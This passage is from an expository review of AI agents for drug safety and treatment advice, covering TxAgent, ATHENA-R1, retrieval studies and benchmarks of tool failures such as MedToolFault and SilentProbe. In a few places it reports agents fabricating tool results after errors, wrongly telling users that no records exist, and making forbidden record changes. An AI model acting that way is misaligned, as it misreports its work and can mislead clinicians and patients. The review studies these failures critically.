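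Heckmann and colleagues raised agreement to 72.0% by choosing a temperature, the setting that controls randomness, separately for each case. They chose it using a measure that includes agreement with the experts, so the method doesn't work for reports that no expert has scored. No single temperature worked better than the others overall.

Both studies have the same last author, Maurizio Sessa, and drew their cases from the same pool of 55,177 reports, but the experts' average Naranjo score was 2.51 in the GPT-5.2 study and 0.74 in the MARCA study. The MARCA team scored each drug-event pair separately, which may explain part of the gap. Such a large difference between the reference standards makes it hard to compare the systems.

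### Details that should not matter

Almost everyone in FAERS had an adverse event, so researchers who test a model's predictions on FAERS alone can count the harms it missed but not its false alarms. In *Robust or Suggestible?*, Liu, Zhang and Bala (2025) used 1,000 FAERS reports on cancer patients to test whether personal details change a model's predictions. They gave ChatGPT-4o and Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a small model adapted to medical text, each patient's age, sex, weight, disease and drug, and asked whether the event in the report would happen. They then added one of 25 personal details to the prompt.

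Because every patient had the event, the accuracy that Liu and colleagues report is simply the share of "yes" answers. These are the figures when the models answered in the role of a general practitioner:

| Detail added | ChatGPT-4o | Bio-Medical-Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Experiencing homelessness | 76.3% | 73.0% |
| Homeowner | 51.8% | 50.1% |
| Less than high school education | 59.8% | 73.7% |
| Postgraduate degree | 54.8% | 45.9% |
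| Uninsured | 58.1% | 66.9% |
| Privately insured | 49.6% | 49.1% |

Both models predicted harm more often for disadvantaged patients. The largest gaps are over 20 percentage points, far too large to be chance with 1,000 records. Liu and colleagues call all these details clinically irrelevant, which is debatable for homelessness, since it can affect how people store and take medicines. Differences by religion are harder to justify. When ChatGPT-4o answered in the role of a patient, it predicted the event for 81.7% of atheists and 56.3% of people described as religious.

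The explanations often did not mention what had influenced the predictions. Bio-Medical-Llama's predictions differed by about 28 points between the least and most educated patients, but its explanations mentioned education in only 4% to 5% of those cases. So most of the difference must come from answers that gave other reasons.

The prompt's wording exaggerates the problem. The prompt stated that the answer without any personal detail was "yes", then instructed the model to take the detail into account and decide again. A model that follows instructions will look for a reason to change its answer. The experiment shows that these two models, both now old, were easy to sway, but not how much a model would change its answer if a patient's record merely mentioned that he rents his home.

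### ATHENA-R1's hypotheses in the records of 5.4 million people

Zitnik's group tried something more ambitious, which was to predict harms that nobody had yet documented well. Many such harms might affect only a certain kind of patient, so Gao and colleagues worked with triads of a main disease, a second disease (the comorbidity) and a drug. An example is high blood pressure, gout and a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart. The method has four steps:

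1. ATHENA-R1 receives a triad and predicts adverse events that arise from the combination.
2. The researchers discard any event that it also predicts from the disease, the comorbidity or the drug alone.
3. A clinician and a general-purpose language model check the rest against the drug-safety literature and favour those with little or no earlier evidence.
4. The researchers test the chosen hypotheses in the records of 5.4 million people at Clalit Health Services, a large Israeli health organisation.

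For each hypothesis, the researchers measured how common the event was in five increasingly narrow groups of patients, the last of which matched the whole triad. They also calculated an adjusted odds ratio, which compares the odds of the event in exposed and unexposed patients, using a regression model to account for age, sex, socioeconomic status and use of outpatient care. Unlike the ROR, this ratio counts patients, including those who did not have the event.

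| Disease and comorbidity | Drug | Predicted event | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, gout | Beta-blocker | Acute kidney failure | 1.84 (1.69–2.00) |
| High blood pressure, gout | Beta-blocker | High potassium | 1.78 (1.59–2.00) |
| Diabetes, ischaemic heart disease | DPP-4 inhibitor | Liver cancer | 1.48 (1.17–1.88) |
| High blood pressure, gout | Diuretic | Squamous cell skin cancer | 1.08 (0.66–1.78) |
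| High cholesterol, underactive thyroid | Statin | Liver failure | 1.04 (0.68–1.58) |
| Diabetes, chronic kidney disease | Metformin | Respiratory failure | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) |

Only the top three of the six results are statistically significant. The two beta-blocker results are hardly separate successes, because they concern the same patients and potassium builds up when kidneys fail.

Some of the hypotheses were also less new than they were meant to be. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work linking beta-blockers to a modest rise in high potassium. Hydrochlorothiazide, a common diuretic, was already known to raise the risk of squamous cell skin cancer, and its US label has included a warning about this since 2020. Step 2 should have removed that hypothesis, since the drug alone predicts the event. The interval for diuretics is so wide that the test could easily have missed a real effect, and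 Gao and colleagues say the test was probably too small to detect a modest one.

### Would narrower groups look worse anyway?

In all six cases, the event was most common in the narrowest group, which Gao and colleagues count as support for the predictions. But each narrower group is also sicker, so most serious events would be more common in it whether or not the drug did harm, and the pattern can't distinguish good predictions from bad ones. For example, respiratory failure was most common among people with diabetes and kidney disease who took metformin, yet the adjusted odds ratio was 1.00.

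The adjusted odds ratios are better evidence, but the regression didn't allow for baseline kidney function or the severity of disease. Doctors often prescribe beta-blockers to people with heart failure or a past heart attack, who tend to have weaker kidneys. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose beta-blockers have no effect on the kidneys at all. People with poor kidney function have a 15% risk of acute kidney failure and everyone else has a 2% risk. Poor kidney function affects 30% of those on beta-blockers and 10% of those who aren't:

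- Risk on beta-blockers: 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 2% = 5.9%
- Risk without them: 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.3%
- Odds ratio: (5.9 / 94.1) / (3.3 / 96.7) = 1.84

A harmless drug would thus produce the same odds ratio the study found. The real differences between the groups may be smaller, and adjusting for age would remove part of them. The narrow confidence interval accounts for chance but not for bias. Gao and colleagues name baseline kidney function and disease severity as the most likely sources of remaining bias, since both influence who gets a beta-blocker and who develops kidney failure.

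The liver cancer result for DPP-4 inhibitors, which lower blood sugar, has a similar weakness. Gao and colleagues note that two newer kinds of diabetes drug, GLP-1 receptor agonists and SGLT-2 inhibitors, may reduce the risk of liver cancer. If many of the comparison patients took those drugs, DPP-4 inhibitors would look harmful even if they had no effect on liver cancer. Randomised trials have found no clear increase in liver cancer with DPP-4 inhibitors.

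Bias could also mask a small risk from metformin, because doctors tend to take patients with the worst kidneys off the drug, which leaves healthier patients on it. Still, metformin's interval is the narrowest of the six and makes a large effect unlikely. ATHENA-R1's prediction had a plausible mechanism, since lactic acidosis can strain breathing. But Gao and colleagues offer a mechanism for all six predictions, so having one didn't distinguish the predictions that held up from those that didn't.

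They also ran positive controls, which recovered known effects such as high potassium from ACE inhibitors in chronic kidney disease (odds ratio 1.59) and less heart failure with SGLT-2 inhibitors (odds ratio 0.57). For negative controls, they paired the drugs with unrelated conditions and found odds ratios close to 1. They conclude that the method doesn't create false associations where no mechanism is plausible.

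That conclusion is too strong for the beta-blocker results. A negative control reveals a bias only if the bias affects the control. Poor kidney function would raise the odds of acute kidney failure and high potassium, but not those of an unrelated condition, so the negative controls could show no association while both beta-blocker results were wrong. The positive controls show that the analysis detects real effects, but a biased analysis could detect them too.

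The odds ratios also don't show whether the harm is specific to people with both gout and high blood pressure, as ATHENA-R1 predicted. Testing that would require comparing the effect of beta-blockers in people with and without gout. Without that comparison, a raised odds ratio might reflect an effect of beta-blockers on everyone, or the link between gout and kidney disease.

Gao and colleagues say the analyses help generate hypotheses but are not evidence of cause. A stronger test would compare people starting a beta-blocker with people starting another blood-pressure drug, match them on eGFR and heart disease, and repeat the comparison in people without gout. To measure ATHENA-R1's own contribution, the researchers could screen hypotheses from its untrained base model the same way and count how many are significant.

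## Whether retrieved evidence improves the answer

Developers give treatment systems access to databases because they expect an answer based on a drug label to be safer than one from memory. For that to hold for the 77-year-old man with diabetes and early kidney disease, the system has to retrieve the passages about metformin and kidney function and use them in its answer, and the passages have to settle whether he should stay on the drug. If each of these three conditions were met 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be met only 73% of the time.

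### Fetching the right passage

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) followed evidence through each stage of conventional retrieval, in which a program searches once and the model then answers. The study used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with a list of the facts an adequate answer must contain. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered every question from memory and again with 16 passages retrieved from PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks and clinical guidelines. Eighteen medical students, residents and fellows made 80,482 judgements about the passages, citations and answers.

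Only 21.8% of the passages contained any of the required facts, and for 31% of the questions none of the 16 passages did. The search ranks passages by how close they are in meaning to the question, and a passage can be close in meaning without helping to answer it. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included some of that material in its answer.

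With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual error fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. These are drops of 12 and 2 answers out of 200, so chance could explain much of them, and the experts agreed only moderately on what counted as factual. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that retrieval didn't help than that it made the answers worse.

Kim and colleagues then searched with the model's draft answer instead of the question, so the search could include terms the question doesn't mention. They also trained a small model on the experts' judgements to discard irrelevant passages before they reached the answering model. The table shows how each kind of retrieval changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model answering from memory. There were 2,374 exam questions and 1,278 published cases from JAMA's medical journals.

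| Model | Exam questions, conventional | Exam questions, improved | Published cases, conventional | Published cases, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The improved method beat conventional retrieval for all nine models that Kim and colleagues tested on the exam questions, and it beat answering without retrieval for seven of them. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, the two most accurate models without retrieval. GPT-5.4's loss of 2.6 points with conventional retrieval is too large to be chance on that many questions, so retrieval did lower its accuracy here. A strong model can already recall most of the information in textbooks and PubMed that bears on an exam question, so irrelevant passages can lower its accuracy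 more than relevant ones can raise it.

Many errors remained even with the improved method. In a sample of the published cases, experts judged 36.3% of the passages that Llama cited to be irrelevant. Searching with a draft answer can also reinforce a mistake. In one child's case, the model first suspected parvovirus B19, so the search targeted that infection and returned nothing on the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne disease.

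### Does this apply to drug databases?

The figure of 21.8% does not apply to a tool that fetches labels. Kim and colleagues searched tens of millions of passages by similarity of meaning, whereas *get_contraindications* matches a drug's name and returns one section of its label. If the model calls the right tool with the right name, the text will be about the right drug. The model can still make other retrieval errors, such as requesting the wrong section or searching for "AV block" when the label says "heart block".

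Structured sources also record facts that ordinary text leaves out. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) took 574 drugs from PrimeKG, a network of drug and disease facts. For each drug they picked three conditions it treats and three contraindications, conditions that rule it out, and checked whether its Wikipedia article or 40 PubMed abstracts named them. The text named 29.0% of the conditions the drugs treat, but only 15.9% of the contraindications. FDA labels covered both about equally. The comparison somewhat favours labels, because PrimeKG's drug facts come from a database that draws on regulatory records. Even so, the shortage in ordinary text is large, and it affects the facts that matter most for safety. Ciprofloxacin, for example, can worsen muscle weakness in people with myasthenia gravis, and a system that searches only abstracts may not find the warning.

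A database record also makes a more exact citation than a passage does. Wang and colleagues' agent, DrugClaw, represents each piece of evidence as a typed record that names its source and links, for example, a drug to a reaction, and it cites the database row itself. It also maps synonyms before it searches, so "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" lead to the same record.

The method used by Kim and colleagues does carry over. They did not test agentic retrieval, but they argue that the same checks apply to it. For ATHENA-R1, clinicians could list the facts a good answer needs, then mark which ones the tools returned and which ones appeared in the answer. A TreatmentPC score combines all of this into one number.

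### Evidence in hand, wrong answer

TxAgent often fails after it has retrieved the right text. Xie and Zhang attribute 48 of its errors on CURE-Bench's 413 validation questions to reasoning or retrieval. They write that in the vast majority of these, TxAgent had gathered enough evidence but gave an answer that the evidence did not support. In the rest, it lacked the ability to answer or didn't call the right tool. They don't give separate counts, but the 48 errors mean that TxAgent misused good evidence on at most about 12% of the questions.

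Kim and colleagues also found that models neglect evidence. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages it received, and Llama cited 27.4%. More worryingly, both models left out facts that they had stated without retrieval. When the search missed a required fact, Llama's coverage of these facts dropped from 46.7% without retrieval to 39.4% with it. When a passage contained the fact but GPT-4o didn't cite it, coverage dropped from 63.2% to 58.8%. The models seem to have limited their answers to what the passages discussed. In a treatment question, the missing fact could be a contraindication that the model knew, and the reader couldn't tell from a fluent, well-cited answer that it had been left out.

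Xie and Zhang think long inputs make TxAgent's problem worse, because its accuracy fell when the reasoning trace passed about 12,000 tokens. They suggest that large amounts of raw evidence make the relevant lines harder to pick out, and they cite earlier work in which longer inputs lowered accuracy even with perfect retrieval. But harder questions also need more lookups, which lengthen the trace, so the difficulty of the questions may explain the drop instead.

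A direct test would be to take questions that TxAgent answers correctly with a short trace, add irrelevant label sections until the trace passes 12,000 tokens, and see whether the answers change. The result would matter for tool design because whole labels are long. *FDARxBench* (2026), a set of questions about 700 labels, reports an average label length of about 7,660 tokens, with wide variation. Two average labels would exceed 12,000 tokens, and the 77-year-old man takes three drugs. Still, TxAgent's score rose when Cofala and colleagues gave it a tool that returns whole labels, so on those questions the benefit of having the full label outweighed any harm from the extra text.

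### When the record leaves the question open

A system can retrieve a relevant record, report it accurately and still give a wrong answer, because the record addresses a slightly different question. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o told one patient that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen. It cited a real study of a 400 mg dose, but that study measured how the body processes the drug and did not compare the safety of doses. TxAgent made a similar error with Prozac and Xolremdi. It applied a restriction on drugs that depend heavily on an enzyme to Prozac, which that enzyme only helps to break down.

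Rayeed and colleagues measured how much it matters whether the record contains the fact. They gave language models questions about contraindications, with closely related diseases as the wrong options, and supplied FDA labels. When the label named the condition, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 55.8%. When it did not, accuracy fell by 4.9 points. If s is the share of questions for which the label names the condition, the average gain in points is

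15.8 × s − 4.9 × (1 − s)

which is positive when s is above 0.24. So on these figures, looking up the label pays off as long as it names the condition in more than about a quarter of cases. But the average conceals a group of patients for whom the lookup makes a wrong answer more likely. These were also small models, none of which exceeded about eight billion parameters in the test with related diseases, and they still got 44% of the questions wrong when the label named the condition.

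A label can also cover a condition without naming it. For example, it may warn about liver disease when the patient has cirrhosis, which Rayeed and colleagues count as not naming the condition. A pharmacist would immediately see that the warning applies. Deciding what to do is much harder when the label doesn't cover the condition at all. Manufacturers often leave patients with serious illnesses out of their trials, so a missing warning may only mean that nobody studied patients like this one.

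The safe answer in such cases is that the record is inconclusive. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ATHENA-R1 does not quantify its uncertainty, and TreatmentPC can't reward it for doing so, because every question has one option that counts as correct. Newer tests do reward models for recognizing that evidence is missing. *FDARxBench* checks whether a model declines to answer when the label lacks the evidence. Wang and colleagues' benchmark includes questions whose correct answer is "no data", and a system loses credit on them if it cites a source anyway.

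### Real tools against imitated ones

To test what the databases contribute, Gao and colleagues left TxAgent unchanged but replaced its tools with a language model. They gave this model each tool's description and the arguments of the call, and instructed it to act as the tool but not to answer if it lacked the knowledge. If TxAgent called *get_contraindications* for Xolremdi, the model would write the contraindications from its training instead of looking them up. The test used multiple-choice questions.

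| What answered the tool calls | DrugPC | TreatmentPC |
|---|---|---|
| The real databases | 93.8% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 67.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% | 74.8% |

TxAgent's accuracy on DrugPC fell by 21.1 percentage points, or nearly 670 questions, when GPT-4o replaced its retrieval tools. DrugPC covers drugs approved in 2024, after the training data of both substitutes ends, so they had to decline to answer or invent information. TxAgent scored lower with GPT-4o as the substitute than GPT-4o did when it answered the questions itself (76.4%).

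The TreatmentPC scores are odd, because the much weaker Llama did better than GPT-4o at imitating the tools. Gao and colleagues comment that more advanced models improve factual consistency, which would fit if the two scores had been swapped. Either way, TxAgent's scores with imitated tools either matched or fell below the 73.5% it got without lookups. The loop of thoughts and tool calls therefore adds nothing on these questions unless the tools return real records.

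The experiment overstates how much a typical model would gain from databases, for two reasons. The questions and their answers come from the same labels that the real tools return. TxAgent was also trained to rely on tool results, so it probably uses an invented label as readily as a real one, and part of the 21 points comes from false records making its answers worse.

### The same text for every model

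Cofala and colleagues tested other models both with and without TxAgent's retrieved text, so their experiment also measures how much the text helps. To get more results from a small set of questions, they used two formats, one that showed the answer options from the start and one that showed them only after the model had written its own answer.

Every model did worse without the text, in both formats. This is stronger evidence for retrieval than the results with imitated tools, because the models were not specially trained to depend on tool results and received no false records. The GPT-OSS models beat TxAgent with this text but not without it, so the text probably contained the evidence needed to answer some of the questions TxAgent got wrong. This supports Xie and Zhang's conclusion from their error analysis, without anyone having to judge case by case whether the evidence was sufficient.

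In this experiment, retrieval was easier when the answer options were visible, but a doctor's question seldom comes with four options. The strongest models that read the retrieved text were GPT-OSS models from 2025, so the results don't show whether a leading model of late 2026 would need it.

### Which models and which questions

On average, retrieval modestly improves answers in medical studies. *RAG-X* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found an odds ratio of 1.35 for models with retrieval compared with models without it, which would raise accuracy from 60% to about 67%, or from 90% to about 92%. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) tested five open models with several search methods and collections and found small, inconsistent gains. The paper suggests that retrieval may help more with highly specialised factual questions than with common health questions, which models can often answer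 from training alone.

Small models gain the most. In the study by Kim and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gained 5 to 7 points after they improved the search, and models half its size did well with TxAgent's evidence. For strong models, the kind of question matters more. GPT-5.4 became less accurate on exam questions when given passages from textbooks and PubMed, but Gemini 3 Pro preview, the most accurate Gemini model without search, gained ten points from search on CURE-Bench. Much of CURE-Bench covers details on specific drugs' labels, which even a large model may not recall exactly. GPT-5 did not gain from ToolUniverse on TreatmentPC, which doesn't fit this pattern, but that test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

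Retrieval is most useful for a specific, documented fact that the model is unlikely to know, such as the maximum dose of a drug approved last year or an uncommon contraindication. It helps much less with choosing between two drugs when the labels permit both, since no label contains the answer. Kim and colleagues advise developers to compare each system with the same model without retrieval, and to repeat the comparison whenever the model, the search method, the collection or the intended use changes.

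A current model can probably reproduce metformin's kidney limits from its training, so retrieving the drug's label may not change the advice for the 77-year-old man. His doctor could still use the retrieved label to check the advice, provided the system cites the passage the advice depends on.

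## When a tool returns an error, nothing or part of the record

Gao and colleagues write that one limitation of ATHENA-R1 is that retrieval errors carry over into later steps. How much harm these errors do depends largely on whether the model can detect them.

### Five ways a lookup can fail

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | The program can't run what the model wrote | The model writes *drug* where the tool expects *drug_name* |
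| Error | The call is valid, but the database doesn't answer | The server times out |
| Empty result | The search runs and matches nothing | The model misspells the drug's name |
| Truncated list | The database returns only some of the matches | Ten labels come back out of several hundred |
| Wrong or outdated record | The record is genuine, but it concerns another product or is an old version | A metformin label from before 2016 |

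Choosing the wrong tool is a separate problem, although it can also end in an empty result.

A malformed call or an error normally produces a message that the model can read. The right response depends on the cause. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test of agents under simulated faults, classes a timeout as fixable by a retry, but not a changed data format. Malformed calls are still common. *MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 107 clinical imaging tasks and found that most failures came from breaking the calling protocol, stopping too early or picking the wrong tool.

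A tool returns an outdated record without an error message. Before 2016, US metformin labels used creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to set the kidney limit, and ruled the drug out for men at 1.5 mg/dL. If the eGFR of the 77-year-old man with diabetes fell from 52 to 47, his creatinine would be about 1.5. He would have to stop metformin under the old label but could continue under the current one.

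Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, define a silent failure as a tool call that appears to succeed but returns information inadequate for the task, with nothing to alert the agent or the user. They confirmed 91 such failures in 198 test cases of ToolUniverse, the tool library behind TxAgent. Of these, 52 arose in the databases' programming interfaces and 25 in the library's own code. Their agent usually told the user when a service was unavailable, but often did not say when a list might be incomplete.

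The 91 cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the researchers tested places where documentation or code suggested a problem. None of the 15 resources they checked by hand supplies drug labels.

### A boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy

Two of TxAgent's published cases show the difference between a failure the model can detect and one it can't. In the first, TxAgent had picked Duvyzat from ten drugs for a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Its search for information on the drug's use in children returned nothing relevant, so it found another tool and got the answer from that.

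TxAgent learned this response from training traces written by GPT-4o, which Gao and colleagues had instructed to keep reasoning and look for more tools whenever a result was empty or not useful. The failure was also easy to spot because current US labels have a section on paediatric use, so there had to be something to find.

### Eight drugs that passed a search for "AV block"

For the patient with high blood pressure and second-degree AV block, TxAgent searched label contraindications, dropped the two of its ten candidate drugs that appeared in the results, and offered the other eight. It treated a drug's absence from the results as evidence that the patient could take it.

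A search can miss a drug because its label uses different words. The labels of verapamil and diltiazem rule them out in second- or third-degree "AV block", whereas atenolol's uses the term "heart block". In openFDA searches, phrases in double quotation marks must match exactly, according to openFDA's *Example drug labeling API queries*. Using a quoted search for "AV block" to exclude drugs would therefore remove verapamil and diltiazem but leave atenolol among the recommendations.

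A drug can also be absent because the list was too short. An openFDA search returns one record unless the request sets a limit, and never more than 1,000 per call, according to *How to use the API*. TxAgent received exactly ten drugs in both cases, which suggests a limit of ten. A short list is more dangerous when it contains contraindicated drugs than when it contains candidates, because a missing contraindicated drug can end up in the answer, while a missing candidate only reduces the patient's options. If, hypothetically, 200 labels matched "AV block" and the tool returned ten at random, a drug with a single label would have a one in 20 chance of appearing.

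The database reports the total number of matches, which can show that some are missing. The sample response in openFDA's *Understanding the API Results* has a limit of 1 and a total of 882 matches. openFDA also explains how a program can page through all the matches. But the model can detect missing matches only if the tool passes on the total.

Even a complete search of the contraindications would miss some risks. The label for clonidine, another blood-pressure drug, doesn't list AV block as a contraindication, but its precautions advise caution in patients with conduction disturbances, which include AV block. "No record found" can therefore mean that the warning uses other words, is in another section or was cut off the end of a list, or that nobody has studied such patients.

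TxAgent could instead have called *get_contraindications* for each of the ten drugs. That takes ten calls rather than one, but the results would include the words "heart block", which the model would probably recognise. If a label were missing, it would be clear which drug lacked one.

TxAgent can also lose part of a record when it summarizes a long result, because it writes the summary from that step's thought, tool call and output, without the patient's question. If the thought was about CYP2D6, the summary of a Prozac label could leave out the warning about heart rhythm.

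### How models react to an empty result

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured what models do when a search fails because of its wording. One commercial people-search service returned 28,417 records for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", with no error either time. The researchers gave twelve models ordinary tasks on services with this kind of hidden vocabulary. The models noticed the failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% of cases, they told the user that no such records existed.

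When the tool description gave only examples of the accepted terms, the models missed the right one in all 88 attempts. When the specification listed every term, they made no such errors in 89 attempts. Some of the authors work for Monid, the company through which they accessed the services, but the effect is too large for that to matter much. A drug library could list the accepted values for short fields such as route of administration, and translate drug names through RxNorm. The conditions in label text have no fixed list of terms, so this wouldn't have helped with AV block.

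*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents sometimes invent a result even when the tool returns an error message. One more search solved the Duchenne case, but in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), most agents kept searching long after the tool had stopped being useful. Even after judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents each chose to stop and answer on at most 7% of questions.

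### MedToolFault

Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, published in November, tested clinical tasks with deliberate faults. A model looks up results in a simulated health record and sometimes has to add an entry. The researchers injected six classes of fault. Most have a rough counterpart in drug databases:

| Fault | In the patient's record | In a drug database |
|---|---|---|
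| Interface drift | The system rejects an argument name and now expects another | A tool or argument has a new name |
| Transient error | The server fails temporarily | The same |
| Stale or incomplete evidence | An old test result comes back | An old label, or ten labels out of hundreds |
| Patient mismatch | The results include another patient's | The label is for a combination product |
| Conflicting sources | A preliminary result contradicts the final one | openFDA and DailyMed hold different versions |
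| Ambiguous write | A new entry times out and may or may not have gone through | None, since the system only reads |

The main experiment used 255 tasks and eight open models with at most 14 billion parameters each. One model ran both with and without written reasoning, which makes nine configurations. Including follow-up experiments, the study contains 127,861 evaluations. A run counted as a success only if the answer was right, the record contained every required change and the model had made no forbidden changes.

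Configurations failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of runs with a fault, on tasks they had solved without one. The models ran with randomness switched off, so the faults must account for nearly all of these failures. These rates measure how much damage a fault does when it occurs, not how often real tools fail.

The table gives the success rates of four configurations on all tasks. The last column covers only the tasks each had solved without faults.

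| Model | No fault | Fault | Fault, with MedGuard | Gain on solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 87.8% | 44.8% | 88.6% | 46.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 51.2% | 75.9% | 20.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 20.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.0% | 25.3% | 32.6% | 13.7 points |

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are the base models of ATHENA-R1 and TxAgent. Zhan and colleagues tested them without the Harvard group's training, and that training might make them more robust. Still, Qwen3-8B's loss of about half its successes is worrying.

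### How MedGuard checks reads and writes

MedGuard is a program that sits between the model and its tools. When the model requests test results, MedGuard fetches them again from the authoritative record, including any further pages of results. It checks that each result has the right patient and test code, and keeps only finalised results. It also retries after a server failure and uses the system's documentation to correct outdated argument names.

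Writing is harder, because a request that timed out may still have gone through. If the entry is a drug order, sending it again could create a second order. MedGuard handles this in four steps:

1. Before writing, it searches the record for equivalent entries.
2. After a timeout, it searches again.
3. If exactly one new equivalent entry has appeared, it treats the write as done.
4. If none has appeared, it repeats the write once. If there are several, it leaves the outcome unresolved.

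The researchers tested 60 timeouts in which the write had gone through. Qwen3-8B created 51 duplicates with a simple retry rule, five with neither the rule nor MedGuard, and none with MedGuard. MedGuard assumes that new entries are visible immediately and that nobody else is writing. When the researchers briefly hid the new entry, each of the four models tested with MedGuard failed all 60 times.

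MedGuard raised the success rate on previously solved tasks in all nine configurations, by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points, but it didn't make every model safer. Among 202 runs that required a write, the number with a forbidden change fell from 67 to 5 for Gemma-3-12B but rose from 125 to 174 for Llama-3.1-8B.

### What carries over to drug databases

TxAgent and ATHENA-R1 write nothing to a patient's record, so they need only the checks on reading. These checks matter on their own, since removing them from MedGuard lowered success in all four models tested, by 6.5 to 15.6 points in three of them.

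The checks work because health records have exact fields, such as a patient number and a test code. A program could also compare a label's RxNorm code with the drug requested, or keep fetching pages until it had every match. But it couldn't use a code to decide whether "heart block greater than first degree" on atenolol's label applies to a patient with AV block, because that takes a human or model who knows that the terms overlap.

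The experiment closest to a drug lookup found smaller gains. It used 100 questions that only required reading patient records, each tested with five different faults. With MedGuard, Qwen3.5-9B's correct answers rose from 89 to 130 out of 500, and GPT-OSS-20B's rose from 133 to 187. Two other models showed no clear change. MedGuard had no clear advantage over written instructions to check identity and evidence. The gain for a drug system will probably be smaller than the 46.6 points at the top of the range.

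### Cross-checking and abstaining

On the main tasks, though, a program made much more difference than instructions. In runs with a fault, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 70.0% of the time with neither, 69.4% with a checklist and 92.2% with the program, MedGuard. This gives developers of drug tools good reason to build exact checks, such as whether a list is complete, into the software.

The software also has to pass on useful error messages. In one follow-up, Qwen3.5-9B's successes fell from 481 to 297 out of 732 with MedGuard, which replaced detailed errors with a generic notice that verification had failed. The model then repeated the same invalid requests. According to *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), the wording of a refusal also determines whether an agent abstains.

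Cross-checking sources helps only if they can differ. Comparing openFDA with DailyMed could reveal a missing or old copy, but not a mistake in the manufacturer's text, since both publish the same submissions. Drugs@FDA is a better check for such mistakes. When two sources disagree, the model shouldn't quietly choose one. The rules of *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should hold back, require it to tell the user about the conflict. If a necessary tool keeps failing and there is no alternative, the model has to report the failure and say that it can't give a reliable result.

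For the patient with AV block, TxAgent could have named the two drugs it had ruled out instead of refusing altogether. It could also have said that it had searched only one section of the labels, and only for the phrase "AV block". The doctor would then have known to check the other eight drugs.

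## What a clinician can verify in a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace makes some faults easy to find but doesn't reveal others. TxAgent's trace for the patient with AV block shows a doctor which phrase the system searched for, but not that some drug labels word the same warning differently.

### Five properties of an answer

Suppose a system advises the 77-year-old man, whose eGFR is 52, to stay on metformin, and cites the label's kidney limit of 30. His doctor might want to check five properties of that advice:

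| Property | Meaning | Who or what can check it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | A tool really returned the cited record | A program that compares citations with the log of tool results | Under a second |
| Support | The record contains what the answer claims | Anyone who opens the record, or a language model, with some errors | About a minute per claim |
| Sufficiency | The trace leaves out nothing decisive | A clinician who knows what to look for, or a program with a list of required evidence | Minutes, or as long as researching the question afresh |
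| Faithfulness | This evidence drove the answer | Researchers who can change the record and run the model again | Minutes of computing, but reading alone can't settle it |
| Correctness | The advice is right for this patient | A specialist, or outcome data from many similar patients | Minutes for an opinion, years for outcomes |

For the metformin advice, the doctor can find the eGFR limit of 30 in the label in an estimated minute or less. Judging whether the retrieved passage is enough to support the advice takes more knowledge, because she has to remember that the advice for an eGFR below 45 is in another section. To test whether the trace reflects how the model reached its advice, someone would have to change the limit in the retrieved label to 60 and see whether the advice changed.

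Grounding combines provenance and support, which are the easiest properties to check. A grounded answer can still be wrong, for example if it relies on an outdated drug label that did come from the database and does state the old limit.

Provenance also depends on a program outside the model recording each tool result, because a model that makes up a drug label can also write a convincing account of retrieving it.

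### Carvedilol for a woman with severe asthma

One of the hospital cases that physicians rated for Gao and colleagues shows how a reasoning trace can have some of these properties without others. A 51-year-old woman has had a heart attack, and doctors reopened the blocked artery with a stent the day before. She also has type 2 diabetes and severe persistent asthma, which she controls with a high-dose fluticasone and salmeterol inhaler, plus albuterol as needed. Her cardiologists want to start a beta-blocker and ask which one suits her best.

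ATHENA-R1 ruled out propranolol because it can narrow the airways. It recommended metoprolol, bisoprolol or carvedilol, describing their profiles in asthma as favourable, and warned that beta-blockers can hide the symptoms of low blood sugar.

Beta-blockers slow the heart by blocking beta-1 receptors. Salmeterol and albuterol help keep the airways open by stimulating beta-2 receptors. Metoprolol and bisoprolol act mainly on beta-1 receptors, but carvedilol, like propranolol, blocks both types, so it would work against her inhalers.

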